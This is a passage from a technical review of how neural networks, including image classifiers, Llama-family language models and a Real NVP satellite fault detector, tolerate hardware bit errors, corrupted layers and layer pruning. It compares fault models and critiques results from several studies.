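| Bits at risk | 2.16 billion | 9.6 million |
| Highest harmless bit error rate | 4 × 10^−9 | 6 × 10^−6 |
| Average flipped bits at that rate | about 9 | about 58 |

VGG16 has 225 times as many weights as LeNetCNN, so the same bit error rate flips 225 times as many bits. LeNetCNN tolerated only about seven times as many flipped bits as VGG16. The task may explain part of this difference. Without any faults, LeNetCNN chooses among ten digits and gets 0.9% of images wrong, while VGG16 chooses among 1,000 kinds of object and gets 35% wrong, so many of VGG16's correct answers probably win by a narrow margin.

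The number of bits also affects the comparison between weights and activations. In VGG16 and ResNet50, another large image classifier, activations tolerated bit error rates up to 50 times higher than weights did. Reagen and colleagues attribute the difference to weight reuse, since an image classifier applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so one bad weight causes errors everywhere. But VGG16 has only about an eighth as many activation bits as weight bits, so the same error rate causes far fewer faults in activations.

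Reagen and colleagues describe all six curves as having a threshold, with little effect below it and a steep decline above. They also found that the highest harmless fault rate was consistently orders of magnitude below the rate at which accuracy collapsed, usually with a gradual decline in between. This long decline fits the one-hit model better than the two-hit model. Failures rise from 1% to 63% when the bit error rate grows by a factor of 100 if one hit is enough, but by a factor of only 14 if two are needed.

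However, LeNetCNN does not fit the model's split between working and ruined networks. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, each trial flipped roughly 6,000 to 10,000 bits, depending on the number format, and the median error was 6.8%. That error is well above the fault-free level but far below the 90% expected from guessing. A typical trial therefore left the network damaged but still working, which suggests that many smaller errors had added up.

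### Why a narrower number range delays the onset

In Reagen and colleagues' tests, LeNetFC, a small digit recognizer, tolerated ten times as many bit errors in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. The 8-bit format has two bits before the binary point instead of three. In the usual encoding for signed numbers, this lowers the value of the top bit from 4 to 2, which halves the largest change a single flip can cause. The network's weights fit within the smaller range, so the 16-bit format's extra range allowed larger errors without improving accuracy.

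Part of the tenfold gain comes from the shorter format having half as many bits to hit, so at ten times the fault rate it received five times as many flips as the longer one. Flips in the seven removed low-order bits were mostly harmless anyway, so the smaller range probably accounts for most of the fivefold increase in tolerated flips. The other networks that could use two bits before the binary point also became more tolerant, but ResNet50 needed all three.

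Networks with one-bit weights are the extreme case, because a flip can only swap one of a weight's two possible values for the other and can never produce an outlier. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) tested two such language models by flipping bits in all their weight tables, with five trials at each rate. With four-bit activations, one of them, BinaryBERT, began to lose accuracy only above a bit error rate of 5%. With eight-bit activations, its accuracy began to fall faster above 2% and reached the 50% chance level at 10%. According to the researchers, wider activations let the same wrong weight change the result more.

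These rates are thousands of times higher than any that Reagen and colleagues' networks tolerated without loss in the 16-bit format. The comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ, but it shows that a language model can keep working at a very high bit error rate when each flip does limited damage.

### Bit errors across whole language models

Ko and colleagues tested two of Meta's Llama language models, Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), at a range of bit error rates. Both models ran in bfloat16. The researchers flipped bits in weights and activations, with every bit position equally likely, and ran 100 trials at each rate. They scored the models on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions where guessing gives 25%.

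At a fault rate of 10^−10, Llama-3.1-8B lost noticeable accuracy and some trials of Llama-3.2-1B collapsed. At 10^−9, every trial of Llama-3.1-8B and most trials of Llama-3.2-1B were at chance level. ResNet-50 (the same type of image classifier as above) was unaffected at 10^−9. At 10^−8, some of its trials collapsed but most stayed reasonably accurate, and by 10^−7 most had close to zero accuracy.

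In a second experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, Ko and colleagues tested the critical-hit model more directly by flipping only the highest exponent bit. At a rate of 10^−11, trials averaged about 1.5 flips, and 10 of 100 fell to near chance. At 10^−12, trials averaged 0.15 flips, and 1 of 100 did.

Cutting the fault rate by a factor of ten cut failures by a factor of ten, as the one-hit model predicts. A two-hit model that matched the 10% figure would predict failures in only about 0.14% of trials at the lower rate. It would still produce at least one collapse in 100 trials about 13% of the time, so one collapse is weak evidence against it. Liu and Chen provide stronger evidence for single hits, since they reproduced collapses in another language model by flipping one bit.

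The one-hit model can also predict the main sweep from the top-bit result. If 90% of trials survive at 10^−11, then 0.9^10, or 35%, should survive at 10^−10, and almost none at 10^−9. This broadly agrees with the results for Llama-3.2-1B, where some trials collapsed at 10^−10 and most at 10^−9. The prediction is rough because the 95% margin of error on 10 collapses in 100 trials allows anywhere from about 40% to 85% of trials to collapse at 10^−10.

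The same experiment shows how much masking depends on bit position. Flips in the sign or mantissa had no significant effect on accuracy until the rate reached about 10^−5. At that rate, flips in a single bit position produce about 1.6 million wrong values per trial.

Llama-3.2-1B has about 1 billion weights, and Ko and colleagues counted 156 billion activations, so activations made up more than 99% of the values at risk. At a fault rate of 10^−11, a top-bit flip would hit a weight in only about one trial in 100, so most of the ten collapses must have started in activations. Counting only weights would understate the number of bits at risk, and if faults affected only weights, performance could start to drop at a much higher fault rate.

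The formula assumes that bits flip independently, but memory defects often corrupt neighbouring bits together. Ko and colleagues repeated the sweep with a mix of faults based on field data, in which most flipped bits came in bursts within a 32-bit block. Accuracy dropped sharply at about the same rates as before, around 10^−10 for both language models. Results varied more between trials, which they think is because bursts hit exponents more often.

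A narrower number range delays the onset in ordinary language models too. In Liu and Chen's test of the 8-bit OPT-125M, 5.2% of trials collapsed. If one hit to a critical bit is enough to cause collapse, about 180 of at most a billion bits were critical, or one in several million. The same calculation for Llama-3.2-1B in bfloat16 gives about 10 billion critical bits among 2.5 trillion, or one in 240. The tests defined failure differently, and only the Llama test included activations, so the exact ratio between these two shares means little. But the share is smaller for the 8-bit model, as its narrower number range would suggest.

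*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* describes a separate sweep of fault rates from 10^−12 to 10^−4 in the weights of language models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, with ten trials per setting. On programming problems, most faulty answers at rates up to 10^−9 were readable but had flawed logic. Above that rate, all of them were malformed text. The change was more gradual on mathematics problems, where some answers mixed languages or stopped early at intermediate rates. Some larger models began to lose accuracy at lower rates than smaller ones, as the critical-hit model would predict if larger models have more critical bits. The researchers caution that size alone does not determine robustness, because the models also differed in design and in their scores without faults.

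The researchers also list typical error rates for real hardware: 10^−12 to 10^−11 for error-correcting memory in data centres, 10^−10 to 10^−8 for on-chip memory at normal voltage, and 10^−8 to 10^−7 for on-chip memory at reduced voltage. Radiation can raise the rate to 10^−5. If these figures are taken at face value, even on-chip memory at normal voltage has error rates in the range where Ko and colleagues' unprotected language models failed.

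Mubarik and colleagues found that quality began to drop only at a much higher fault rate. Across their 16 networks, it stayed within 1% of normal while at most one value in 10,000 had a random flipped bit. For 16-bit values, this is a bit error rate of about 6 × 10^−6, or 60,000 times the rate at which Ko and colleagues saw collapses. Part of the gap is probably due to where the faults were injected. Mubarik and colleagues mostly targeted attention scores and the outputs of certain blocks, while Ko and colleagues injected faults throughout the weights and activations. A function called softmax converts attention scores into shares that add up to 1, so a single enormous score can receive the whole share, but the value passed on is never larger than 1.

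An experiment can miss both the flat section and the drop if its lowest nonzero fault rate is too high. *SANAI* (2026), which presents a method for protecting stored weights, reports that unprotected language models collapse at any bit error rate above zero. But the lowest nonzero rate it tested was 1%, which is 100 million times the rate at which Ko and colleagues first saw collapses.

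## What happens as more layers are corrupted

The curves so far come mostly from experiments that spread faults over a whole network and raised the fault rate. An experimenter can instead corrupt more and more layers, each in the same way. Average performance may then fall in a straight line, drop steeply and level off, or hold steady for a while before it collapses. The result depends on how many layers are critical, how errors from different layers combine, and whether residual connections let the signal pass around a damaged layer.

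### Two models of the curve

In both models below, performance means the score above chance as a percentage of its fault-free value. An undamaged network has a performance of 100%, and a network at chance has 0%.

The first model assumes that c of a network's L layers are critical. Corrupting any one of them reduces the network to chance, and corrupting the others does nothing. If an experimenter corrupts k layers at random, there are C(L, k) ways to choose them, and C(L − c, k) of those choices avoid every critical layer. The chance of hitting at least one critical layer, which is also the average loss, is

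1 − C(L − c, k) / C(L, k)

An experimenter can choose three of 32 layers to corrupt in 4,960 ways. If four of the layers are critical, 3,276 of those choices avoid them, so the network survives 66% of trials and the average loss is 34%.

The second model has no critical layers. Each corrupted layer multiplies the remaining performance by a fraction r, so k corrupted layers leave r^k of the original performance. If r is 0.9, the first corrupted layer lowers performance by 10 percentage points and the second lowers it by 9, which is 10% of the remaining 90.

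The average losses for a network with 32 layers are:

| Corrupted layers | Share of layers | One critical layer | Four critical layers | Each layer leaves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 34% | 27% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 70% | 57% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% | 95% | 81% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

With one critical layer, the formula reduces to k/L, which is a straight line. With four, the curve flattens early. The first eight corrupted layers cause a drop of 70 points, and the last 16 cause a drop of only 5. The layers added late are just as important as the others, but by then most trials have already hit a critical layer, and corrupting more layers in those trials does no further damage.

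In neither model does the curve start flat, because no later corrupted layer does more damage on average than the first one corrupted. A curve that stays flat for the first few corrupted layers and then drops needs another explanation. Some layers may be able to substitute for one another, or errors may do harm only once they have accumulated.

### Why the average curve cannot separate the models

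If r is 0.86 instead of 0.9, the second model gives almost the same results as the first model with four critical layers. Its losses at 3, 8, 16 and 32 corrupted layers are 36%, 70%, 91% and 99%, and the two curves never differ by more than about 4 points. With 30 trials per point, the critical-layer network's average loss at eight corrupted layers has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance alone could hide the difference.

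The match can even be exact. If each corrupted layer has a 10% chance of ruining the network and otherwise does no harm, the share of trials that survive k corrupted layers is 0.9^k. This equals the second model's average curve, even though each trial either survives or collapses, as in the earlier example of fatal spots.

These cases differ in the scores of individual trials. With eight corrupted layers, about 30% of trials in the network with four critical layers score as if there were no faults, and the rest score at chance. In the gradual model with r at 0.86, every trial keeps about 30% of its performance with the same number of corrupted layers.

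To find out whether particular layers are responsible, the experimenter also needs to record which layers each trial corrupted. If the first model holds, every layer corrupted in a surviving trial is harmless, and 60 trials with three corrupted layers each would usually be enough to identify all 28 harmless layers. If failure depends on where faults land inside a layer, the same layer will appear in both surviving and failed trials.

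### How errors pass from layer to layer

A corrupted layer passes wrong values to the next layer, which can enlarge the errors, shrink them or pass them on unchanged. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, worked out how an ordinary layer affects errors that have spread over many values. They measure the relative error, which is the typical size of the error divided by the typical size of the correct values.

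Each output of the layer is a sum of m products of an input and a weight. If inputs, errors and weights are independent and centred on zero, their variances follow

var(output) ≈ m × var(input) × var(weight)

var(output error) ≈ m × var(input error) × var(weight)

The variances of the signal and the error grow by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. For example, if values of about 2 carry errors of about 0.2, a layer that triples its inputs produces values of about 6 with errors of about 0.6, still 10% of the signal.

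Huang, Xue and colleagues checked this by flipping bits in different layers of two image classifiers, VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, at a bit error rate of 10^−6. The relative error varied only a little across later layers. The researchers attribute the remaining variation mainly to functions such as ReLU, which can filter out errors and which the derivation ignores.

Li and colleagues found that faults in later layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet were more likely to change the answer than faults in earlier ones. Both networks have normalization layers, which give an early error more chances to shrink before it reaches the output. In NiN, which has no normalization layers, faults were about equally harmful throughout the network.

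Residual connections provide a bypass. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write the final state of such a network as a sum of the input and every layer's contribution:

x_L = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

If a fault silences one layer, its term disappears and the others remain. But each layer computes its term from the running total at that point, so every later layer receives a different input from the one it had in training. The effect is small if the silenced layer normally changes the total only a little, and large otherwise. Gromov and colleagues therefore expected losing an early layer to do more harm than losing a late one, the opposite of the pattern in AlexNet.

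The bypass also carries errors. If a layer adds a wrong value to the running total, the error stays there unless a later layer cancels it or the correct values grow so large that it no longer matters.

### Predicting joint damage from single layers

Testing every combination of layers is rarely possible. A 32-layer network has about 10.5 million sets of eight layers. Corrupting one layer at a time and calculating the joint damage from the results would take much less computation.

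Huang, Xue and colleagues propose a way to do this. They treat errors from different layers as independent, so their squares add:

E = √(E_1² + E_2² + … + E_L²)

Here E_1 is the relative error at the network's output when only layer 1 is corrupted, E_2 is the error when only layer 2 is corrupted, and so on. Two layers that each cause a relative error of 0.3 together cause 0.42, not 0.6, because random errors partly cancel. To test the formula, the researchers drew 32 random combinations of bit error rates for the layers of VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, with each layer's rate set to 0, 10^−5 or 2 × 10^−5. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones.

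They then convert relative error into accuracy. For a classifier that chooses between two classes, they derive

accuracy = ½ + ½ erf(1/E)

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows from zero. Suppose a 32-layer classifier has perfect accuracy without faults and each corrupted layer causes a relative error of 0.5. The two formulas together give:

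| Corrupted layers | Combined relative error | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 94.9% | 10% |
| 8 | 1.41 | 84.1% | 32% |
| 16 | 2.00 | 76.0% | 48% |
| 32 | 2.83 | 69.1% | 62% |

Corrupting one layer barely reduces accuracy, because the error is rarely large enough to raise another class's score above the correct one's. For eight corrupted layers, the formulas give a joint loss of 32%, while multiplying the single-layer loss by eight gives only about 4%. Single-layer accuracy can therefore badly underestimate joint damage, even when single-layer error predicts it well. In this example, accuracy also stays nearly flat at first as more layers are corrupted, unlike in the two earlier models.

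For more than two classes, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that begins at the fault-free accuracy A_0 and ends at chance, which is 1/n for n classes:

accuracy = 1/n + (A_0 − 1/n)(1 + e^(−ms)) / (1 + e^(s(E − m)))

The constants m and s set the position and steepness of the drop. This formula uses A_0 − 1/n instead of the published A_0 + 1/n because only the minus sign gives the right accuracy when E is zero.

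Huang, Xue and colleagues tested their accuracy predictions at 31 bit error rates between 10^−7 and 10^−4. When they ran a single image 10,000 times at each rate, a theoretical curve for many classes came close to the measured accuracy. It was less accurate on 10,000 different images because it doesn't account for differences between images. A curve with two constants fitted to only four measured points matched both tests.

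In their most practical test, the researchers looked for the three layers of VGGNet-11 most worth protecting. The network has eight convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, so there are 56 ways to choose three. They measured the network's accuracy for each choice at a bit error rate of 5 × 10^−5, keeping the three chosen layers free of faults. Testing every choice on about 10,000 images takes about 560,000 runs.

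The shortcut needed only 8,000 runs. The researchers injected faults into one layer at a time, measured the relative error on 1,000 images, and used the results to calculate the error for every combination of layers. Because the squares of the layers' errors add, the best three layers to protect are always the three with the largest individual errors. In the full test, protecting those three gave the highest accuracy of all 56 choices.

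This is good evidence that interactions between the layers were too weak to change the best choice, but it does not show that the method would rank the other 55 correctly. Both networks also stored their values as integers, which limits the size of each error. In 32-bit floating point, one flipped exponent bit can outweigh every other error in the network, so treating the total as a sum of many small errors would be much less reliable.

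Testing layers one at a time can also fail to predict the damage from corrupting several at once. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reset layers of trained networks to their weights from before training. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, resetting any one layer above the first did little harm, but resetting all of them together ruined its performance. Residual networks behaved similarly, though the researchers could reset up to half of their layers without serious harm by choosing them carefully.

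In such a network, testing layers one at a time would find only one critical layer. The network can compensate for the loss of any other single layer, but not for the loss of too many at once. Resetting a layer also replaces all its weights, while the faults in Huang, Xue and colleagues' tests changed a small fraction of the bits. Adding squared errors may work for light damage spread over many layers but fail when whole layers lose their function.

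### Removing whole layers

Removing a layer from a residual network sets the layer's contribution F(x) to zero and leaves the bypass intact. Researchers usually do this, called pruning, to make networks smaller and faster. Their results also show how performance changes with the share of damaged layers, in much larger networks than most fault-injection studies cover.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared a plain 15-layer image classifier with a residual one. Removing any single layer from the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, each with its own bypass. Removing one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect, and removing any other single block made no noticeable difference.

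The researchers then removed several blocks at random from the residual network. It misclassified about 6% of images when intact and about 20% with 10 of its 54 blocks (19%) missing. They describe the drop in performance with 20 blocks (37%) missing as severe. Because removing the second ten blocks did more damage than removing the first ten, the results fit neither of the two simple models, in which each additional failed layer does less damage.

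Veit and colleagues explain the early tolerance by counting paths. At each block, the signal can go through the block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2^54 possible paths. Removing one block closes half of them, and removing ten leaves 2^44, or about one in a thousand. (They give the figure as roughly one in a million, but 2^10 is only 1,024.)

Short paths are more likely to survive. A path through x blocks stays open only if none of those blocks is missing, so the fraction that survives the removal of d out of n blocks is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x). This is the survival formula from the critical-layer model, with the path's own blocks as the critical layers. In the 54-block network it gives:

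| Blocks removed | Open paths through 5 blocks | Open paths through 17 blocks | Open paths through 27 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.005% | almost none |

Most paths go through about 27 blocks, but Veit and colleagues found that almost all the weight updates during training came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. Many of these shorter paths remain open after ten blocks are removed. The number of open paths is only a rough guide to performance, though, because removing blocks also alters the inputs to blocks on the paths that stay open.

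#### Language models

Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven language models with 32 to 80 layers each. For each number of layers to remove, they chose the run of consecutive layers that changed the model's internal state least, measured by the angle between the states before and after the run. After removing the run, they usually retrained the model briefly, a step they call healing.

They scored the models on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy stayed fairly level at first and then dropped sharply to chance:

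| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy reached chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (three sizes) | about 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen (two sizes) | about 20% |

The largest Llama-2 model scored about 69% when intact and kept most of that score until it had lost around 40% of its 80 layers. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the same model got worse as soon as any layers were missing. The point at which performance starts to fall therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

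Whether performance collapses suddenly also depends on how it is measured. After healing, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same share of layers where accuracy fell to that level.

More recent work has found that models tolerate the loss of layers less well in tasks that require reasoning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed up to a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the intact model. The table gives two models' scores after retraining, as percentages of their intact scores. The average includes a second programming test.

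| Model | Layers removed | Mathematics | Programming | Summaries | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 32 (6%) | 93% | 81% | 98% | 86% |
| | 3 (9%) | 93% | 76% | 96% | 80% |
| | 6 (19%) | 82% | 66% | 79% | 70% |
| | 8 (25%) | 76% | 63% | 75% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 28 (7%) | 94% | 82% | 93% | 86% |
| | 3 (11%) | 90% | 63% | 91% | 72% |
| | 5 (18%) | 82% | 66% | 85% | 70% |
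| | 7 (25%) | 59% | 35% | 80% | 52% |

These averages decline from the start. If each removed layer leaves about 93% of the remaining performance, a figure that matches the scores after two removals, the second model predicts every later average to within 9 percentage points. This fit is loose, and retraining at each step may have hidden a sharper drop.

The choice of layers can matter more than their number. The table's Llama results come from removing the layers that changed their input least. When Shrestha and colleagues instead removed two layers (6%) from the end of the model, it kept 87% of its mathematics score but only 4% of its summary score. A curve that plotted either score against the share of layers removed would describe only that choice of layers and that task.

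The researchers also removed one layer at a time. Some removals barely mattered, while others sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming. Some models missing a layer still wrote fluent text but made mistakes in simple sums or left brackets unmatched in code. The researchers regard these tests as a way to find out what can go wrong, not to predict the effect of removing several layers.

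*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even very few layers could eliminate the benefit a model gets from reasoning longer before it answers. Scores on knowledge tests stayed stable, but the damaged models repeated themselves in loops and checked their own work less. A small amount of retraining recovered little of the loss.

### How removal differs from random corruption

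A corrupted layer can add wrong values to the running total, whereas a removed layer adds nothing. If the total is about 1 in size and a layer normally contributes about 0.1, removing the layer changes the total by about 0.1. Flipping a few low mantissa bits in the layer changes the total far less, but flipping the top exponent bit of one 32-bit value can change that value by 10^38. Random faults in a layer can therefore do either less or more harm than removing it.

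Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks in their residual network, so that these blocks received inputs meant for other parts of the network and added the wrong contributions. The error rate rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs. This suggests that residual networks can tolerate some wrong contributions as well as missing ones, at least when the wrong ones come from healthy weights.

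In pruning studies, researchers also choose which layers to remove, whereas hardware faults can hit any layer. Gromov and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model did clearly worse on MMLU when they removed random layers than when they removed the consecutive layers their method selected. This may be partly because removing consecutive layers creates only one place where a layer receives unfamiliar input, while removing scattered layers creates several. The long flat sections in their results therefore can't show how a model would respond if the same share of layers failed at random, which is closer to what Greco and colleagues tested in their satellite network.

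Retraining makes the difference even larger, because a network can't be retrained first when its chip develops a fault in use. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, the Llama model with eight of its 32 layers missing and no retraining solved 0.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 79.3% when intact. Retraining raised the score to between about 25% and 60%, depending on the data and method.

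## A satellite study that varied both layers and fault rate

Greco and colleagues varied both the share of corrupted layers and the fault rate within them in a small network that detects malfunctions in a spacecraft's power supply. Damage levelled off well before every value was wrong. The researchers attribute the levelling off to the design of the network's layers, which always pass on half of their input unchanged.

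### How the detector works

*Physics-Informed Real NVP for Satellite Power System Fault Detection* (Cena, Albertin and colleagues, 2024) describes the original detector, which was trained on data from ADAPT, a laboratory power system that NASA built to test ways of finding malfunctions. The training data included only readings from normal operation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network learned how likely any set of readings is in normal operation, and it raises an alarm when a new sample's likelihood falls below a threshold. Training also penalized the network for generating readings that broke the physics of the circuit, such as different voltages on the two sides of a closed switch. *Self-supervised Real NVP for on-board satellite fault detection* (Cena, Albertin and colleagues, 2026) presents a lightweight version for the limited computers on satellites.

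The network is a Real NVP, a design that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Density estimation using Real NVP*. It transforms the data in several steps until normal samples follow a bell curve, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Each step is a coupling layer, which splits its input into two halves, x_1 and x_2, and computes

y_1 = x_1

y_2 = x_2 × e^(s(x_1)) + t(x_1)

The first half passes through unchanged. It also goes into two small neural networks, s and t, which set the scale and the shift for the second half. If x_2 is 0.3, the scale factor e^s is 2 and the shift is −0.5, then y_2 is 0.1. The next coupling layer swaps the halves' roles, so every value eventually changes.

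The final score of a sample x is

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + (sum of all s values)

where z is the output of the last coupling layer and p_Z is the bell curve. The sum corrects for how much the layers stretched or squeezed the data. Faults can therefore change the score by moving z or by changing the sum.

In this detector, s ends in a tanh function, which keeps its values between −1 and 1. So unless the arithmetic fails, one coupling layer can stretch or shrink a value by a factor of at most about 2.7, however badly faults damage s. The shift network t ends in a linear function, so its output has no such limit.

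### The experiments

Greco's (2025) master's thesis, *Fault Injection in Normalizing Flow Models for Space Applications*, describes the same experiments in more detail. The smallest model has four coupling layers, and its s and t networks are 32 units wide. It stores its 480,472 weights and biases in 64 tables, which is consistent with 32 ordinary layers that each have one table of weights and one of biases. The researchers appear to have counted these ordinary layers when they set the share of corrupted layers.

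The researchers corrupted the weights, the biases or both in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the layers, using zeros, random values or bit flips. They then compared 18 models with four or six coupling layers, three to five layers in each s and t network, and 32, 48 or 64 units per layer. They averaged each model's results over three copies trained on different parts of the data. Greco also tried 20 runs per setting instead of ten and found little difference.

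The smallest model was a weak detector even without faults. It caught 95.1% of the malfunctions but raised false alarms on 56.9% of the normal samples, so its accuracy was 68.2%. When the original detector of Cena and colleagues caught 95% of malfunctions, its false-alarm rates were 10.1% and 0.5% on two versions of the test. Greco lists a weight of zero for the physics penalty, so the penalty may not have affected the training of the models that received faults.

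### What the SDC rate hides

Normal samples make up about 52% of the test data, but the smallest model misclassifies most of them even without faults, so the SDC rate excludes the misclassified ones. Of the remaining samples, about 67% are malfunctions and 33% are normal.

Because of this mix, two useless detectors can have very different SDC rates. If faults make the detector raise an alarm for every sample, its SDC rate is only 33%, because it still flags every malfunction. If they stop it from ever raising an alarm, the rate is 67%. Accuracy on the full test data is almost the same in both cases, at 48% and 52%.

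The comparison of 18 models used a different set of samples, those that every model classified correctly without faults. Only 167, 360 and 93 of the 2,179 test samples in the three versions of the data met this condition, and on average 81% of them were malfunctions. The SDC rates of useless detectors on the two sets are:

| Behaviour of the damaged detector | Smallest model tested alone | Comparison of 18 models |
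|---|---|---|
| Always raises an alarm | 33% | 19% |
| Raises an alarm at random half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Never raises an alarm | 67% | 81% |

A low SDC rate in the 18-model comparison could therefore mean that the model is robust or that it raises an alarm for everything. Greco also set the SDC rate to 100% whenever the output contained infinity or NaN. An operator could easily notice such a failure, so it is not silent in the usual sense.

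### Raising the fault rate within layers

The smallest model tolerated many faults before the onset at a fault rate of about 0.8%, which is about 3,800 weights and biases when every layer is corrupted. However, these faults were zeros and random values, which are unlikely to be as extreme as the result of a flip in the top exponent bit.

Greco gives the same approximate onset for tests with 20% to 100% of the layers corrupted. If only the total number of faults mattered and all layers were the same size, corrupting a fifth of the layers would move the onset to about 4%. A single rounded figure for all the tests is too coarse to show how much the onset moved.

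The plateaus at about 30% for zeros and 10% for random values also refer to the fault rate. A caption in the Greco and colleagues paper labels the horizontal axis as the percentage of layers, but the text describes it as the fault rate. The text is almost certainly right, because the lowest share of layers they tested was 20%, so a plateau could not have appeared at 10%. The two percentages therefore show where damage levels off as more values are corrupted in each layer. They do not show that corrupting more than 10% or 30% of the layers is harmless.

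Bit flips produced a different pattern. When the researchers flipped the same bit position in 10% of the values in every layer, the damage peaked at bit 25, in the middle of the exponent. They link this peak to how often each bit is 1 in the network's weights, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. Any weight between 1/128 and 1/8 in size has a 0 at bit 25 and a 1 at bits 26 to 29. Flipping bit 25 in a weight of 0.05 multiplies it by 16, giving 0.8. Flipping bit 26 divides it by 256, which has nearly the same effect as setting it to zero. Flips in bit 30 gave an even higher SDC rate, but outright failures, which count as 100%, raise that figure.

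### Raising the share of corrupted layers

Greco's tests of the smallest model at several fixed fault rates give the most direct evidence on the share of layers. When 10% of the weights in each corrupted layer were set to zero, the SDC rate stayed about the same whether the faults affected 20% of the layers or all of them. At fault rates of 20% and above, the SDC rate rose steeply once about 60% to 80% of the layers were corrupted. Setting biases to zero had about the same effect whatever the share of corrupted layers.

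The effect of corrupting more layers therefore depends on the fault rate within them, at least for zeros in weights. Tests at a 10% fault rate alone would suggest that the number of corrupted layers hardly matters, while tests at 20% alone would suggest a threshold.

The late jump does not fit the simple models in which the first corrupted layer does the most damage on average. Errors may have built up until they changed the answers. The jump could also have occurred because layers were corrupted in a fixed order that reached a critical layer late. Greco does not state whether each run drew a new random set of layers.

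The researchers varied the share of corrupted layers in the 18 models while holding the fault rate at 10%. When faults set values to zero, models with deep s and t networks and few units per layer did worst, especially as the share of corrupted layers grew. Extra units reduced the damage. But when the faults hit only weights, models with more units tended to degrade more, so the results don't support a general rule that wider networks are safer. When they instead corrupted every layer and raised the fault rate, the differences between models almost disappeared.

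Random values gave less regular results. Models with four coupling layers behaved erratically at 40%. Greco and colleagues call this figure an injection rate, but it is probably the share of corrupted layers, since this comparison held the fault rate at 10%. Models with six coupling layers were stable except at one setting, where the deeper ones did worse. This setting is 40% in the paper and 20% in the thesis. The researchers take the erratic results as a sign that even small disturbances can hurt these models, but with so few runs per setting, the results could also be due to chance.

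### Whether zeros or random values do more harm

When every layer of the smallest model was corrupted, zeros did more harm than random values in weights but less in biases. Greco and colleagues suggest that zeros cut connections, whereas the effects of random weights partly average out. Across the 18 models, however, random values gave higher SDC rates than zeros.

The disagreement may come from the metric. Suppose one type of fault makes the detector raise an alarm on every sample, while another makes it miss 20% of the malfunctions and raise false alarms on 40% of the normal samples. In the test of the smallest model alone, the first type would have an SDC rate of 33% and the second about 27%. With the samples used for the 18 models, the rates would be 19% and about 24%, so the order would reverse even though the detector behaves the same way under each fault type.

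The damage also depends on how much each fault changes a weight. Setting a weight of 0.05 to zero changes it by 0.05. Replacing it with a random number that is typically about 1 in size changes it about 20 times as much, but a random number of about 0.01 changes it about as much as zeroing does. The researchers describe the random values as Gaussian noise but don't give their typical size, so the comparison with zeros applies only to the noise they used.

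### Faults in layer outputs

The researchers also corrupted the outputs of layers while the network ran, leaving the weights intact. In one set of tests, they changed only the final outputs of the s and t networks. The SDC rate rose linearly with the fault rate, and faults in the shift t did less harm than faults in the scale s.

The score formula may help explain the straight line. Setting a random 10% of the s outputs to zero removes about 10% of their sum from the score, and setting 20% to zero removes about 20%. This explanation is incomplete because the same faults also alter z, and the SDC rate need not follow the score exactly.

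The pattern changed when the researchers corrupted the outputs of every layer inside the scale networks (s) and shift networks (t). The scale networks withstood random values well but were the most vulnerable part when a large share of outputs was set to zero. Random values did the most harm in the shift networks, especially in their final linear layer. The tanh outputs of the scale networks were the most robust to bit flips, as their limited range would suggest.

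Greco and colleagues report that faults did more harm in the last coupling layers than in the first, but the order of the layers is uncertain. For these tests, Greco describes layer 0 as the input layer and higher-numbered layers as deeper. Elsewhere in the thesis, a sample passes from layer 3 to layer 0 in both the scoring algorithm and the text. If the tests used that order too, the most harmful faults were in the first coupling layer a sample reached, where they could affect all the later ones.

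### Testing the explanation of the plateau

Greco and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's structure. They argue that even if every weight and bias is zero or random, the input still passes through the coupling layers and can drive the output on its own. They also point to the tanh and linear functions at the ends of the s and t networks.

The case where everything is zero is simple enough to work out. Each ordinary layer computes f(0), which is 0 for ReLU, tanh and a linear function. The networks s and t therefore both output zero, and the coupling layer computes

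y_2 = x_2 × e^0 + 0 = x_2

Both halves now pass through unchanged, and so does the whole sample in every later coupling layer. (Greco's scoring code runs the formula in reverse, but the result is the same.) The sum of the s values is also zero. With a standard bell curve, which Dinh and colleagues used, the score of a sample with D readings v_1 to v_D becomes

log p(x) = −(D/2) log(2π) − ½(v_1² + v_2² + … + v_D²)

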